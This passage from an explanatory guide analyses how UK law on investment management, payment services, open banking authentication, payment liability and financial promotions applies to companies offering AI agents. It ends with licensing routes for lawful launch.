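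Article 37 refers to "circumstances involving the exercise of discretion" and does not require a human to exercise it trade by trade. The company could still argue that discretion requires a mind and that software only calculates, but this is also difficult to reconcile with the copy trading precedent, since a copying program is even less likely to have a mind than a language model is.

The argument is stronger when the user's instructions are more exact. "Sell the share if its published annual profit falls by more than 10%" leaves little to interpret, but "Sell if the outlook gets worse" leaves the model to interpret "worse", and different models might well produce different answers. If several people given the same instruction and market data could all follow it properly and still make different trades, the agent probably has discretion.

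### The argument that the user can always stop it

Being able to cancel a trade, sell a holding or switch the agent off gives the user useful protection, but it doesn't show that the user makes the investment decisions. The FCA mentions on its page that people who copy a trader can also disconnect their money, yet it still classifies the service as management.

App designers may be tempted to give the client a limited time to approve, change or cancel a trade, and to let the trade go ahead if the client does nothing. ESMA considers this portfolio management because the trade does not need the client's intervention. It thinks a service is probably portfolio management too if the client can set stop-losses, which sell a holding once it falls to a certain price, or close positions that the firm has opened.

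So an agent that tells its user "I'll sell 200 units at 3pm unless you object" is making the decision itself, because it will sell even if the user is asleep. If it instead says "I'll sell 200 units if you reply yes by 3pm", the user decides, because the agent won't sell without a yes.

ESMA's briefing is not binding, even on EU regulators, and was published after the UK left the EU. It is still worth taking seriously because it applies the 2012 answer, which the FCA says it supports. A company that wants to depart from the briefing would need to explain why the FCA should accept that answer but reject a natural application of it.

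### Cash, crypto and other assets

An agent that moves cash between ordinary savings accounts is not managing investments, even if it chooses the accounts and never asks the user, because these deposits are not among the investments in article 37. Such an agent could be useful, since the FCA's Mills Review estimated that £300 billion is in low-interest accounts. But the agent may be initiating payments, which the Payment Services Regulations cover.

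Under the FCA's guidance, the company may be accepting deposits if it collects users' cash in its own account and either lends the money to others or finances its business to a material extent from the money or the interest on it. Accepting deposits is a separate regulated activity, and generally one for banks.

Gold coins and buy-to-let flats are also outside article 37, but a contract for differences on the gold price is within it. Bitcoin is not normally a security, so an agent that can trade only bitcoin is probably not managing investments. The coming UK cryptoasset regime may cover its trades instead. EU crypto law already treats managing crypto portfolios as a separate service, and ESMA's *Does automated trading fall within the scope of MiCA crypto-asset services?* (2025) applies the copy trading guidance to that service.

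A cash product can also come within article 37 because of what the company promises. The article covers discretionary arrangements under which the assets may include securities, if the company has held the arrangements out as ones under which the assets would include them. Suppose the example company advertises an agent that keeps users' money in savings accounts "until the time is right, then moves it into funds". Even if the agent never buys a fund unit, the company may have been managing investments from the start.

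## When an agent makes payments or reads bank accounts

Starting a payment and reading a bank balance can both be regulated services under the Payment Services Regulations 2017 rather than FSMA. Those Regulations have their own list of services and licences. The Electronic Money Regulations 2011 have separate licences for issuing electronic money, which is roughly a prepaid balance that businesses other than the issuer accept as payment.

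The FCA's guidance on the two sets of regulations is in chapters 15 and 3A of its Perimeter Guidance Manual. The FCA Handbook's *PERG 15.3 Payment services* lists eight payment services. Of these, an AI agent is most likely to provide payment initiation, account information or money remittance.

The business test also differs from the one in FSMA. Under the FCA Handbook's *PERG 15.2 General*, the test is whether a company provides payment services in the UK as a regular occupation or business activity. A FSMA licence for credit broking or investment advice doesn't cover those services, though a bank's permission to accept deposits does.

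### What is in force and what may change

The 2017 and 2011 regulations still apply, with amendments, but the Treasury plans to rewrite much of both. It published its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) on 14 July, and the consultation closed on 6 October, according to Linklaters. The Treasury accepts that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and may not fully suit payments by agents, and it asks whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change.

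Some smaller reforms are already in force. Payment firms can delay a payment by up to 72 hours if they reasonably suspect a fraudster has tricked the customer into making it. Stricter rules on how payment and e-money firms protect customers' money have applied since 7 May 2026, as The Payments Association's *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* notes.

The Treasury intends to keep the list of regulated payment services in legislation and leave more of the detail to the FCA. Payment initiation and account information would stay on the list, but the Treasury is consulting on whether their definitions are still suitable. A company that launches an agent now is subject to the existing definitions.

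### Four ways to pay a £60 bill

Suppose the example agent's user owes an electricity company £60. The permission the example company needs depends on where the money goes and whose systems the agent uses. In the table, "open banking" means the system banks use to give licensed third parties access to customers' accounts, with the customers' consent.

| How the agent pays | Who provides which service | What the example company needs |
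|---|---|---|
| It enters the user's saved card at the electricity company's online checkout | The user's bank issues the card, and the electricity company's card processor collects the payment | Probably no payments licence |
| It starts a bank transfer through open banking | The example company, or a licensed partner, provides payment initiation | Authorisation as a payment institution, unless the partner provides the service |
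| It spends from a prepaid wallet | The wallet's issuer issues electronic money and makes the payment | An e-money licence if it is the issuer; possibly authorisation for payment initiation if it isn't |
| The example company collects £60 from the user and sends it to the electricity company | The example company provides money remittance | Authorisation as a payment institution, or registration as a small one |

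When the agent pays with a saved card, the example company receives the card details but never the money. Payment initiation means starting a payment, at the user's request, from an account held with another provider. Typing in a card number probably doesn't count, although the definition could be read to cover it. In a card payment, the merchant's side requests the money, and the category was designed for services that connect to the payer's online bank.

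The company does not have to keep the card number. Freshfields' *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026) describes schemes in which card networks replace the number with a single-purpose token for the agent, and the user sets spending controls on the token. But if the company issues its own virtual card for the agent to use, it is issuing a payment instrument, which is another of the eight services.

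A bank transfer also goes straight from the user's bank to the electricity company. But here the company that starts the transfer provides a payment service, called payment initiation, even though it never handles the money. The law firm Harper James says that firms offering this service should apply for authorisation as a payment institution. Registration as a small payment institution, a lighter regime for firms whose payments average no more than €3 million a month, doesn't cover it.

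Many technology companies would rather use a licensed partner's connection to the banks. If the user goes to the partner's own screen, accepts its terms and asks it to make the payment, the partner is probably providing the service. This is harder to argue if the user deals only with the example company, which promises to pay the bills and rents the connection. The company might then act as the partner's agent in the legal sense. The FCA Handbook's *PERG 15.1 Introduction* explains that agents of payment institutions don't need their own authorisation, but the institution must register them.

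A browser agent can provide payment initiation without any partner. If it logs in to the user's online bank with the user's password and sends £60 to the electricity company, it has started a payment online, at the user's request, from an account held elsewhere. The company running the agent may be offering a payment service by accident unless it blocks banking websites or stops the agent before the payment page.

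Companies use "wallet" for two different products. One is an app that stores cards and works much like the saved card above. The other holds a balance, such as £200 that the user loads for the agent to spend. The issuer of that balance is the business that owes the user the money, even if another company's software decides how to spend it. If a licensed e-money firm issues the balance, the example company doesn't need its own e-money licence. But the wallet may also be a payment account, and a company whose agent sends orders to a payment account at another firm is carrying out payment initiation.

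The balance may also be held in a stablecoin, a cryptoasset designed to hold a steady value against a currency such as the pound. The Treasury's consultation says that stablecoins are not currently regulated for payment transactions. It proposes to bring certain UK-issued stablecoins within the payments rules, so an agent that pays in stablecoins could later need a payments licence to keep doing so.

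The example company faces the most regulation if it collects the money itself. Taking £60 from the user to send to the electricity company is money remittance, even if the example company holds the money for only a few minutes. If users leave money with it for future bills, it may also be running payment accounts or issuing electronic money.

One exclusion could help a company that buys things for its users. It covers payments through a commercial agent, meaning someone with authority to negotiate or conclude a purchase or sale on behalf of the payer or the payee, but not both. The company behind an AI agent might qualify if it finds a pair of trainers, agrees the purchase for the user and passes the payment to the shop. It would struggle to qualify if it also had authority to sell for the shop. The exclusion is a poor fit for the electricity bill, because the user already has a contract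 with the supplier and the company negotiates nothing.

### Why "we only supply the technology" often fails

The 2017 Regulations exclude technical services that support payment services, provided the supplier never has possession of the money. The exclusion covers work such as processing and storing data, checking identities and running communication networks. A company that hosts a bank's own payment assistant, under contract to the bank, can probably rely on the exclusion.

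However, the exclusion expressly does not cover payment initiation or account information services. Almost every provider of these services would otherwise qualify for it, since neither service requires the provider to hold money and both consist largely of moving data. This rule is less flexible than the test for arranging investments, where a company can argue about how much value it adds. If the company behind an agent provides payment initiation, it cannot use the exclusion, however technical its work is.

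So the company needs to show that it isn't providing the service at all. Buckingham Capital Consulting, which advises firms on regulation, distinguishes between an AI business that provides the payment service itself and one that only supplies technology to a regulated institution. Contracts help to show that a company is only a supplier, but one that takes the user's instruction, chooses the account and sends the order will struggle to argue that someone else provides the whole service.

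### Reading accounts is a separate service

The example agent's feature for showing balances and spending must be classified separately, whether or not the agent can make payments. An account information service provides consolidated information online about one or more payment accounts that the user holds with other providers. This includes information the company has processed first, so the definition covers an agent that turns six months of transactions into "you spend £240 a month on takeaways" as well as one that only lists the transactions.

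A company that offers only this service can register as an account information service provider, which is less demanding than full authorisation. It may still need to register if it buys the data from a licensed aggregator. Under the FCA's guidance, the service provider is the business that provides the consolidated information to the user at the user's request. In the example, that is the company with the chat window, so it would have to register or become the aggregator's agent, unless the aggregator actually provides the service to the user.

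An account information service must involve payment accounts, which include current accounts and most credit card accounts but generally not pensions or fixed-term savings accounts. A user who uploads a bank statement and asks a chatbot to summarise it is probably not receiving an account information service either, because the company has no access to the account. That isn't certain, though, because the definition refers to information on accounts and doesn't say how the provider must get it.

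A registered company needs the user's explicit consent, may look only at the accounts the user has chosen, and can't use the data for other purposes. An agent that reads transactions to show the user a budget therefore can't quietly use them to decide which lender's offer to display. If the user wants the agent to fill in a loan application from the same data, the company should get consent for that too.

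Users must authenticate with their bank when they first connect an account. They used to have to repeat this every 90 days, but FStech's *UK watchdog scraps 90-day reauthentication rule for Open Banking* reports that the FCA dropped the requirement. The company must still ask users every 90 days whether they want the access to continue.

Large AI companies may in future have to pay for this access. The Treasury reports concern that they could use banks' free connections at very large scale, and it wants the FCA to be able to decide when banks may charge. It is presumably thinking of cases such as an agent that checks balances every few minutes for millions of users.

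### Proving who is paying

Strong customer authentication is the check that a bank or other payment provider must normally make when a customer starts an electronic payment or accesses their account online. The customer must supply at least two of the following: something they know, such as a password; something they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, the check must also be tied to a specific amount and payee. If the customer approves £60 to the electricity company, that approval can't be used to send £90 to someone else.

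An AI agent can't provide a fingerprint, and giving it the user's password and access to their text messages would defeat the purpose of the check. Freshfields suggests that the user could authenticate once, and the agent would then carry a token as proof. The token would expire after a set time and work only for certain payments. But the firm also notes that no current rule explicitly covers authentication by anything other than a human, so companies may need to ask the regulators whether such a design complies.

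Some exemptions let later payments go through without a fresh check, for instance repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. They suit a £12 subscription better than an agent's payments to a different shop each week. Banks have good reason to be cautious about applying these exemptions more widely, because if a bank omits a check that the law required, the customer generally doesn't bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless they acted fraudulently.

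The government has committed to revoking the authentication provisions in the 2017 Regulations so that the FCA can write rules based more on outcomes. Those rules could accommodate agents, but the current check still applies in the meantime.

### Consent to a payment that happens later

Authentication shows who gave an instruction, but not what they consented to. Under regulation 67, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it or to a series of payments that includes it. The payer can therefore consent in advance, so a payment can be authorised under either option in the FCA's consumer guidance: approving each transaction or setting limits beforehand.

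Having the user approve each payment is the simpler option legally. The agent prepares the payment, the user sees the amount and payee in their banking app and approves it, and the bank gets a clear record of consent to that transaction. This is less convenient, and people who approve thirty payments a week may stop reading the details.

Limits set in advance can work in several ways, and it matters a great deal who enforces them:

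- **The bank.** A variable recurring payment is a standing permission for a licensed provider to start payments up to agreed limits. The bank can reject a payment that exceeds them.
- **The card issuer or network.** The user caps spending on the agent's token, and the issuer or network can refuse anything above the cap.
- **The wallet.** The agent can't spend more than the balance, so a £200 wallet limits the loss even if the software ignores every other instruction.
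- **The agent's own company.** The user types "no more than £200 a month", and the company's software is supposed to obey. The bank may know nothing about it.

Variable recurring payments have so far been used mainly for "sweeping", which means automatically moving money between a customer's own accounts. Businesses began receiving them this year under a new open banking scheme. The Treasury wants to give payment initiation providers a right to lodge permissions for these payments with banks. That would help an agent pay regular bills, but a permission tied to a known payee is little use for buying from an unfamiliar shop.

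Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that a clause in the terms of service is not enough for this kind of consent. The company has to turn that consent into limits its system can apply, including approved payees, frequency, duration and when the agent must ask again. Users must also be able to withdraw consent. If a user types "stop paying my bills" into the chat, the company should make sure this cancels both the agent's task and any permission lodged with the bank. Otherwise, the bank may go on treating later payments as authorised.

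### The mistaken £180 payment

Suppose the user lets the example agent pay household bills of up to £200 a month. The agent misreads a water bill for £18.00 and pays the water company £180.00, which is £162 too much.

If the user did not authorise the payment, their bank must refund the full £180 by the end of the business day after it learns of the problem. This applies even if a payment initiation provider sent the order, although the bank can recover the money from a provider that was at fault. The user must report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months. If the user did authorise the payment, the bank generally owes nothing for carrying it out, so whether the user gets the £180 back depends on how they set the limit.

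| What happened | Must the bank refund the £180? |
|---|---|
| The user approved "£180 to the water company" in the banking app and didn't notice the error | Almost certainly not |
| The bank had agreed to the £200 limit, and this was the month's only payment | Probably not |
| The bank had agreed to the £200 limit, but a £45 phone bill had already gone out, so the total came to £225 | Very likely, and the full £180 rather than the £25 excess |
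| Only the example company knew about the £200 limit, and the total came to £225 | Unclear |
| The agent paid by saved card, within the limit | Possibly, under a rule on unexpected amounts |

A user whose agent stayed within the limit could still argue that they had agreed only to pay their bills, and that no bill for £180 existed. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, sees the same difficulty with a £100 monthly budget. It is less clear what "unauthorised" means, the firm says, when the user is not specifically authorising any one transaction. The bank would answer that the law allows a customer to consent to a series of payments, in a form agreed with the bank, and that the bank never agreed to check water bills. The bank probably has the better argument, at least where it enforced the limit properly.

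If only the example company knew the limit, the user and the bank each have a case. The user never agreed to spend £225. The bank might argue that the company appeared to have the user's authority, because the order came with valid credentials that the user had given the company. But the bank has to prove that the payment was authenticated, and a record that someone used the credentials isn't necessarily enough to prove that the user authorised it. If the user gave their password to an unlicensed company, the bank might also allege gross negligence, which can leave the user with the whole loss.

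The card rule entitles the payer to a refund of an authorised payment started by or through the payee if the authorisation didn't state the exact amount and the payment was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. A water bill ten times the usual size seems to qualify, and the user would have to claim within eight weeks. But it's hard to decide what counts as the authorisation. The rule could apply if it was the user's general instruction to pay bills, which stated no amount, but not if it was the agent's entry of "£180.00" at the checkout.

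Whatever the bank's position, the user may have a claim against the example company. A business that supplies a service to a consumer under a contract must use reasonable care and skill, and it can't exclude that duty in its terms. Misreading £18.00 as £180.00 looks like a fairly clear breach of that duty. The user can also ask the water company for the £162 back, which is probably the quickest remedy, though not if the payment had gone to a stranger. If the agent had entered the wrong account number, the bank would usually only have to make reasonable efforts to recover the money.

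If a fraudster tricks a consumer into sending a bank transfer, the sending firm must usually reimburse the consumer, up to £85,000, and the receiving firm bears half the cost. The sending firm may be able to deduct an excess of up to £100 from the reimbursement. Freshfields suggests that regulators could use this scheme as a model for agent payments. It isn't clear that the scheme already covers cases where a fake invoice deceives the agent and the user never sees it.

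Ashfords explains why a simple rule on who bears the loss would be hard to write. Few people would trust an agent with money if they bore the loss from every payment within their limits, but useful services could become too expensive to offer if providers bore the loss from every payment that surprised the user. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might split authorisation into stages, starting with the user authorising the agent to act within specified limits. Such a rule would at least reflect the fact that the user agreed to the £200 limit but not to the £180 payment.

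### What the FCA asked banks and other firms

Albu reports that the FCA asked licensed firms in November about recognising a customer's agent, knowing the limits of its authority, deciding whether to take payments from it or its wallet, and handling liability and customer support afterwards. Agents are easier to recognise through some channels than others. A licensed payment initiation provider has to identify itself to the bank, but the bank learns only which firm sent the order, not whether a person or a model chose the payee. A card token made for agents could carry that information. A browser agent that uses the customer's password may look just like the customer, except that it acts faster. Freshfields points out that many fraud systems react to several payment requests in quick succession, which a legitimate agent can produce in seconds.

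A bank may have less freedom to refuse agents than the FCA's question implies. It must treat a payment order from an authorised payment initiation provider in the same way as one from the customer, unless it has objective reasons not to. It can deny the provider access only for justified reasons, backed by evidence, that relate to unauthorised or fraudulent access, so a general dislike of AI would not be enough. An unlicensed company whose software logs in with customers' passwords has no such right, so the bank is much freer to block it.

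The Consumer Duty could be used to argue both for accommodating agents and for restricting them. Freshfields asks whether it effectively requires firms to accommodate autonomous payments for customers who want them, but also says that protecting customers could sometimes mean restricting agents' access altogether. A firm might reasonably accept small payments to known payees and ask the customer to confirm a large payment to a new one.

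When an agent pays from a wallet it controls, the firm receiving the payment has to find out who owns the money as well as who authorised the payment. A wallet from a licensed e-money firm has an identifiable issuer that has checked its customer. If only the agent's software holds the keys to a crypto wallet, there may be no identifiable issuer and no customer check, and the receiving firm may be unable to tell whom to repay if the payment was a mistake.

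Businesses can settle some of the liability between them in advance by contract. Ashfords recommends that these contracts specify who checks the user's limits, who watches for suspicious behaviour, who keeps the records and who pays for losses. Otherwise the AI company, the wallet provider and the bank may each describe itself as a limited intermediary. A bank can make such a contract with a partner, but it may have none with the company behind an agent that the customer has chosen.

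### Proposals for agent identity

The Mills Review suggests a verifiable identity for agents, which would answer the FCA's question about recognising them. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the suggestion covers two identities, one for the human who grants the authority and an "Agent ID" for the AI agent itself. A bank could check both to see that a particular agent was acting for a particular customer.

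It would also need to know what the customer had allowed. The review therefore calls for a way for consumers to give agents limited authority that firms can verify and the consumer can revoke. The UK has no standard framework for doing this across several firms, and the review describes existing consent models as too closely tied to a human approving something at one moment.

Companies are setting their own rules before there is a common standard. According to Freshfields, some payment platforms give access only to registered agents. This may work well within one card network, but the review warns that separate standards might be incompatible. An agent might then have one identity for card payments and another for bank transfers, each with different limits.

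In October, PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reported that the FCA planned a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The review says firms will also need records of what the agent was authorised to do at the time, the data it relied on, what it did and what resulted. For the £180 payment, such a record would show the £200 limit and the figure the agent took from the water bill. This would make the mistake much easier to prove, but the law on who pays for it would still need to be settled. According to the review, firms are expected to keep requiring human approval until then.

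## When an agent's messages are financial promotions

A company can break the restriction on financial promotions with a single message from its agent, even if it carries on no regulated activity, because the restriction is separate from the general prohibition. *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, Section 21* (2000) bars an unauthorised company from communicating, in the course of business, anything that invites or induces people to engage in investment activity, unless an authorised firm has approved the content or the message fits an exemption.

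"Investment activity" includes buying and selling most investments, taking out many loans and signing up for services such as portfolio management. The list resembles the one in the Regulated Activities Order, but most of that Order's exclusions don't apply. An exclusion may let the example company pass its users' orders to a licensed broker without authorisation for arranging, but the company still can't have its agent urge people to place those orders. Electronic money isn't on the list, so the agent can encourage users to top up a prepaid wallet.

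### Who communicates, and in what course of business

The FCA explains the terms of section 21 in *PERG 8 Financial promotion and related activities*. A company acts in the course of business if it has a direct or indirect commercial interest in the message. This test is much easier to meet than the business test for advice. A provider whose chatbot recommends a fund in one conversation out of ten thousand may be able to argue that it isn't in the business of advising, but it has no similar argument under section 21.

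Communicating includes causing someone else to communicate. The FCA places primary responsibility for written material on whoever is responsible for its overall contents, and for speech on the speaker's employer. For an AI agent, the obvious equivalent of the employer is the company that offers it. If a fund manager pays that company to have the agent promote a fund, the fund manager is causing the communication and the company is making it. A model developer that only supplies the model may not be communicating the promotion, since the FCA doesn't treat people who design or print advertisements for others as communicating them.

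A company in California is subject to the same restriction if its message can have an effect in the UK, as a message to a user in Leeds clearly can.

### When an answer becomes an inducement

A message is an invitation or inducement only if it is promotional. The FCA asks whether a reasonable observer, considering all the circumstances, would think that the communicator meant to persuade or incite the recipient to invest, and that the message tries to do so. A message that only gives facts doesn't meet this test, even if it leads someone to buy. A recommendation not to buy a fund can't be a financial promotion, although it can be advice.

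The FCA's examples from websites are a fair guide to what an agent can say. A table of interest rates and charges is information, and so is a system that finds every product matching the user's requirements. The table can become an inducement if it picks out the "top ten" accounts as good buys. An online decision tree that uses someone's circumstances and goals to recommend a product is an inducement, and a personal agent often does much the same in conversation.

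The position is less clear when a language model praises an investment without anyone having planned it. Suppose a general-purpose chatbot tells a user that ABC Global is "a brilliant fund, and you should get in now", although its provider has no deal with the fund and never asked the model to sell anything. The provider could argue that this is not an inducement, because ministers told Parliament in 2000 that an inducement involves design or purpose. But the FCA's test is objective, and an observer who sees only the conversation may well think the message was meant to persuade. If the provider did earn commission on the fund, its argument would be very weak.

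### Approving text that nobody has written yet

An authorised firm can communicate a promotion without breaching section 21, even if its licence doesn't cover the product, although it may have to follow the FCA's rules on what promotions contain. If the example company obtained a licence for credit broking, its agent could promote funds without another firm's approval. But the company would still need the right permission to advise on funds or arrange purchases of them.

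An unauthorised company can ask an authorised firm to approve its promotions. Since 7 February 2024, the approving firm has generally needed a specific permission from the FCA. It doesn't need that permission to approve promotions it prepared itself or those of an unauthorised company in the same group. It also doesn't need it for promotions by its appointed representative, a business whose regulated activities it has taken responsibility for, if the promotions relate to those activities.

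The exception for a firm's own promotions could help the example company. A licensed fund manager could write an advertisement, approve it for the purposes of section 21 and let the agent display it. An unlicensed company can't pass on an advertisement without that approval, even if it came from a licensed firm.

Approval applies to the content of a communication, which is a problem if the agent writes a new message for each user. If an approver checks three sentences and the agent turns them into 200,000 different messages, the approver hasn't seen what any of the users will read. Approving the model's instructions instead wouldn't solve this, because they aren't the content that users receive, and they might produce a careful sentence for one user and "you can't lose" for another.

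A safer design is to store the approved advertisement as fixed text and have ordinary code insert it, so that the model can't change a word. But if the model introduces the advertisement with "this one is perfect for you", that introduction is probably a second, unapproved promotion. A template with a blank for the current interest rate seems manageable, because the approver can check the wording and the number's source, but it is much harder to approve a blank that the model fills with its own reasons for investing.

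Authorised firms can't approve "real time" promotions. The Treasury's *The Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (Financial Promotion) Order 2005* (2005), or Promotion Order, defines these as promotions made in a personal visit, telephone conversation or other interactive dialogue. Messages on a website count as non-real time, even though a chat with an AI agent sounds like an interactive dialogue. The FCA also considers that a phone call with an "intelligent machine", like a questionnaire, is not an interactive dialogue. But that guidance dates from 2013, and a voice agent that can answer objections and keep selling is much closer to a human caller. If a company had its agent promote investments by phone, a court might disagree with the FCA.

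### Exemptions an agent might use

The Promotion Order contains dozens of exemptions. The most interesting one for AI agents covers one-off promotions. It certainly applies if the message is for one person, the product reflects that person's circumstances and the message isn't part of an organised marketing campaign. The FCA gives the example of a tailored reply to a question in an internet chatroom.

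An agent's personalised answers may therefore be easier to defend under section 21 than the same advertisement sent to everyone. But a tailored recommendation is also very likely to be advice, and the company may need authorisation for that anyway, so the exemption is most useful to a company that has some other reason for not needing authorisation. It probably won't help if the company has set its model to mention ABC Global whenever a user has spare cash, because that looks like a campaign even if the wording of each message differs.

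Three other exemptions are worth checking:

- **Generic promotions.** A message may say "ISAs are great" if it doesn't identify, even indirectly, a provider or anyone who carries on a relevant activity. If the example agent adds "and I can buy the funds for you", it probably loses the exemption by identifying its own company as an arranger.
- **Introductions.** An agent may encourage a user to contact an authorised firm if its company isn't in the same group and keeps no reward from anyone except the user. The user must not have sought investment advice from the company, unless the company declined to give it and suggested an authorised adviser. The exemption doesn't cover introductions to credit brokers or, since 15 July 2026, to lenders offering most buy now, pay later credit.
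- **Savings accounts.** Promotions for ordinary deposits are exempt if they include certain details, such as who takes the deposit, whether it is regulated and what compensation scheme applies. An agent that promotes savings accounts has a fairly easy route to compliance, provided the model never leaves those details out.

There is also an exemption for journalists, but a person acting as a journalist must devise the content, and it is hard to describe a chatbot's answer that way.

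### Four messages

The table applies these rules to a company with no licence. DEF Invest is an imaginary licensed broker.

| Message | Is it a financial promotion? | What the company needs under section 21 |
|---|---|---|
| "ABC Global charges 0.15% a year", in reply to a question about its cost | Probably not | Nothing |
| "ABC Global is a great way to start investing", placed in an answer because the fund manager paid | Yes | Approval of those words |
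| "You have £4,000 sitting idle. Open an investment account with DEF Invest today", sent unprompted | Yes | Approval, unless an exemption applies |
| DEF Invest's own advertisement, which a social platform shows unchanged | Yes | Approval, or the exemption for hosting |

The first message names a product but doesn't encourage the user to buy it. The same sentence would be riskier if the user had asked which fund to buy and the agent mentioned only ABC Global, since choosing one fund can imply a recommendation.

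Payment doesn't automatically turn information into a promotion. The FCA accepts that the publisher of a factual table may receive money for the customers it generates. The second message is a promotion because of the words "a great way to start investing", and labelling it "sponsored" wouldn't change that. A neutral paid placement is possible in theory, for example if the fund manager pays for a place in a complete list of funds sorted by cost, though advertisers may not want to pay for that. If a payment puts one fund in an answer to "what should I do with £5,000?", the user can reasonably take it as a suggestion to buy, even if the wording is factual.

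The third message directly invites the user to open an account. If the company sends it to everyone with more than £3,000 in their current account, it is probably part of a campaign, so the one-off exemption won't apply. If DEF Invest pays the company for each new customer and the company keeps the money, the exemption for introductions won't apply either. The company could take out the broker's name and the offer to open an account, leaving only a general remark that people with spare cash might consider investing. The message would then very likely be exempt as a generic promotion, if it were a promotion at all.

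### Mere conduits and hosts

The FCA considers that a website carrying banner advertisements communicates them. A social platform that shows the fourth message therefore needs approval for the advertisement or an exemption of its own, even though the platform did not write it.

Article 18 of the Promotion Order exempts a mere conduit, such as a postal or telephone company. The conduit must communicate the message as part of an activity whose principal purpose is to transmit or receive other people's material. Someone else must have devised the whole message, and the conduit must not select, modify or otherwise control its content. Removing illegal material doesn't count as control.

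Article 18 doesn't apply to electronic commerce communications, which probably include most advertisements on a social platform. For these, article 18A has separate exemptions for transmitting, temporarily storing and hosting material, with conditions taken from the Electronic Commerce Regulations 2002. A company that transmits messages must not choose who receives them, which is a problem for targeted advertising. The hosting exemption usually suits a platform better. It covers storing material that users supply, as long as the host doesn't know that the material is unlawful and removes it promptly after finding out. A platform will struggle to claim that it didn't know an advertisement was unlawful after the FCA has asked it to take the advertisement down.

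An agent can easily take its company outside both articles. Suppose a user asks how to start trading currencies, and the platform's agent finds a broker's advertisement and summarises it as "DEF Invest lets you start with £50, and its users love it". The platform still hosts the original advertisement, but the advertiser didn't supply the summary; the agent chose what to include and reworded it. If a journalist repeats another person's recommendation and has editorial control over its form and content, the FCA treats the journalist as communicating it. The company behind an agent that writes the summary seems to have at least as much control.

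The company has a better argument if the agent only passes on a message addressed to its user. In the FCA's view, a friend or adviser who faithfully relays a promotion isn't communicating it, as long as they add no encouragement. An agent that reads its user's email and reports "DEF Invest has offered you an account with no fees until June" is doing something similar. If the agent adds "I'd take this one", the company has probably made a new promotion.

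### The FCA's record on influencers and platforms

So far the FCA has mostly prosecuted individuals over social media promotions. In May 2024 it charged nine people over an Instagram account called @holly_fxtrends, as Coyle (2026) reports in *UK reality-TV 'finfluencers' sentenced over illegal investment promotions*. According to Fortune (2024), the FCA alleged that one of the nine had paid reality TV stars with a combined 4.5 million Instagram followers to promote the investments.

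Seven of the influencers pleaded guilty, and Southwark Crown Court sentenced them in February 2026. FX News Group's *Southwark Crown Court sentences seven influencers for promotions of unauthorized FX trading* lists a fine of £3,750 for Lauren Goodger, a fine of £600 for Biggs Chris and a conditional discharge for Rebecca Gormley, plus costs in each case. An article on the legal site Mondaq described the fines as surprisingly small. Credit Connect's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* (2026) reports that the FCA's actions against influencers rose by 174% in 2025, though that increase is hard to interpret without the number of cases.

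The FCA has also led two international "weeks of action". In the first, in June 2025, it made three arrests, sent seven cease and desist letters and issued 50 warnings, which it expected to lead to more than 650 takedown requests. The second began on 20 April 2026 and involved 17 regulators. The FCA asked social media platforms to take down 120 accounts, on which it had found 1,267 illegal advertisements. These figures are for Meta's platforms, where the advertisements reached at least 2,338,372 UK accounts.

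Other cases have followed. Aaron Chalmers, from the reality show *Geordie Shore*, pleaded guilty, and in November a court sentenced him and another influencer, Jason Agbodza, for promoting an unauthorised currency trading scheme (Professional Adviser, *Geordie Shore star and finfluencer sentenced for promoting high-risk investments*, 2026). Chalmers had promoted it to more than two million followers (Coleman, *Aaron Chalmers Fined £3,072 for Illegal FX Promotion*, 2026). The FCA has also charged Lucy Beck over promotions on social media. She has pleaded not guilty, and in July the FCA confirmed that she had a trial date (Professional Adviser, *Court sets trial date in illegal financial promotions case*, 2026).

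The cost of prosecuting influencers one at a time may be part of the reason why the FCA wants platforms to stop illegal promotions at source. By August two of its operations had cost almost £250,000, according to Professional Adviser's *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits almost £250,000* (2026). In April the FCA complained that platforms weren't doing enough to enforce their own policies, which allow only authorised firms, or advertisers with an authorised firm's approval, to target UK consumers with financial advertisements. It found that 66% of 1,267 advertisements came from firms or individuals already on its public Warning List.

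None of these prosecutions was against a platform, but that is little reassurance for a platform that adds an agent. The FCA can prosecute an influencer for a post the influencer wrote, but when the platform's own agent writes the promotion, the platform is the obvious target. The cases against the seven influencers also show that someone can be prosecuted for promoting another person's scheme, and a company that takes money to have its agent recommend a broker is in the same position.

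Checking a firm's name against the Warning List before an agent mentions it would be an easy precaution, and a company that skipped it would find it harder to argue that it had taken all reasonable care. But the check would only catch firms that the FCA already knows about. It also wouldn't make the agent's other promotions lawful, because an unauthorised company needs approval or an exemption even to promote a legitimate fund.

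## Ways to launch lawfully: a licence, an authorised partner or a narrower product

A company that finds a regulated feature in its agent can apply for its own licence, work under another firm's licence, leave the regulated step to a licensed partner, or narrow the feature so that it no longer needs a licence. It can choose differently for each feature, and a company with a broad personal agent will probably have to.

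| Route | Main costs | Time | Control | Who answers for errors | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own FSMA authorisation | Application fee, capital, compliance staff, yearly fees and levies | Months, plus preparation | High | The company and its senior managers | The agent outgrows the firm's permissions |
| Own payments authorisation or registration | Similar, but lower for account information alone | Three months for a complete application, plus preparation | High | The company | The company assumes the licence covers loans or funds |
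| Appointed representative | The authorised firm's charges | 30 days' notice to the FCA, after the firm's own checks | Shared | The authorised firm, for the business it has accepted | The agent does something the firm never accepted |
| Authorised partner | A share of revenue, and technical work | Depends on the negotiation | Low over the regulated step | The partner for its service, the company for the rest | The company still advises or arranges |
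| Narrower product | Lost features, and testing | Usually the shortest | High over what remains | The company, under ordinary consumer law | The model does the forbidden thing anyway |

### Applying for a licence

An application to the FCA starts with a list of permissions. Each one specifies an activity and, where relevant, the investments and types of customer it covers. The company should probably request only the permissions its agent will need in the first year. Extra permissions can lead to higher capital requirements and more questions from the FCA, which can also cancel a permission that a firm hasn't used for 12 months. If the company later wants to add an activity, it has to apply to vary its permission and wait for the FCA's decision before it releases the feature.

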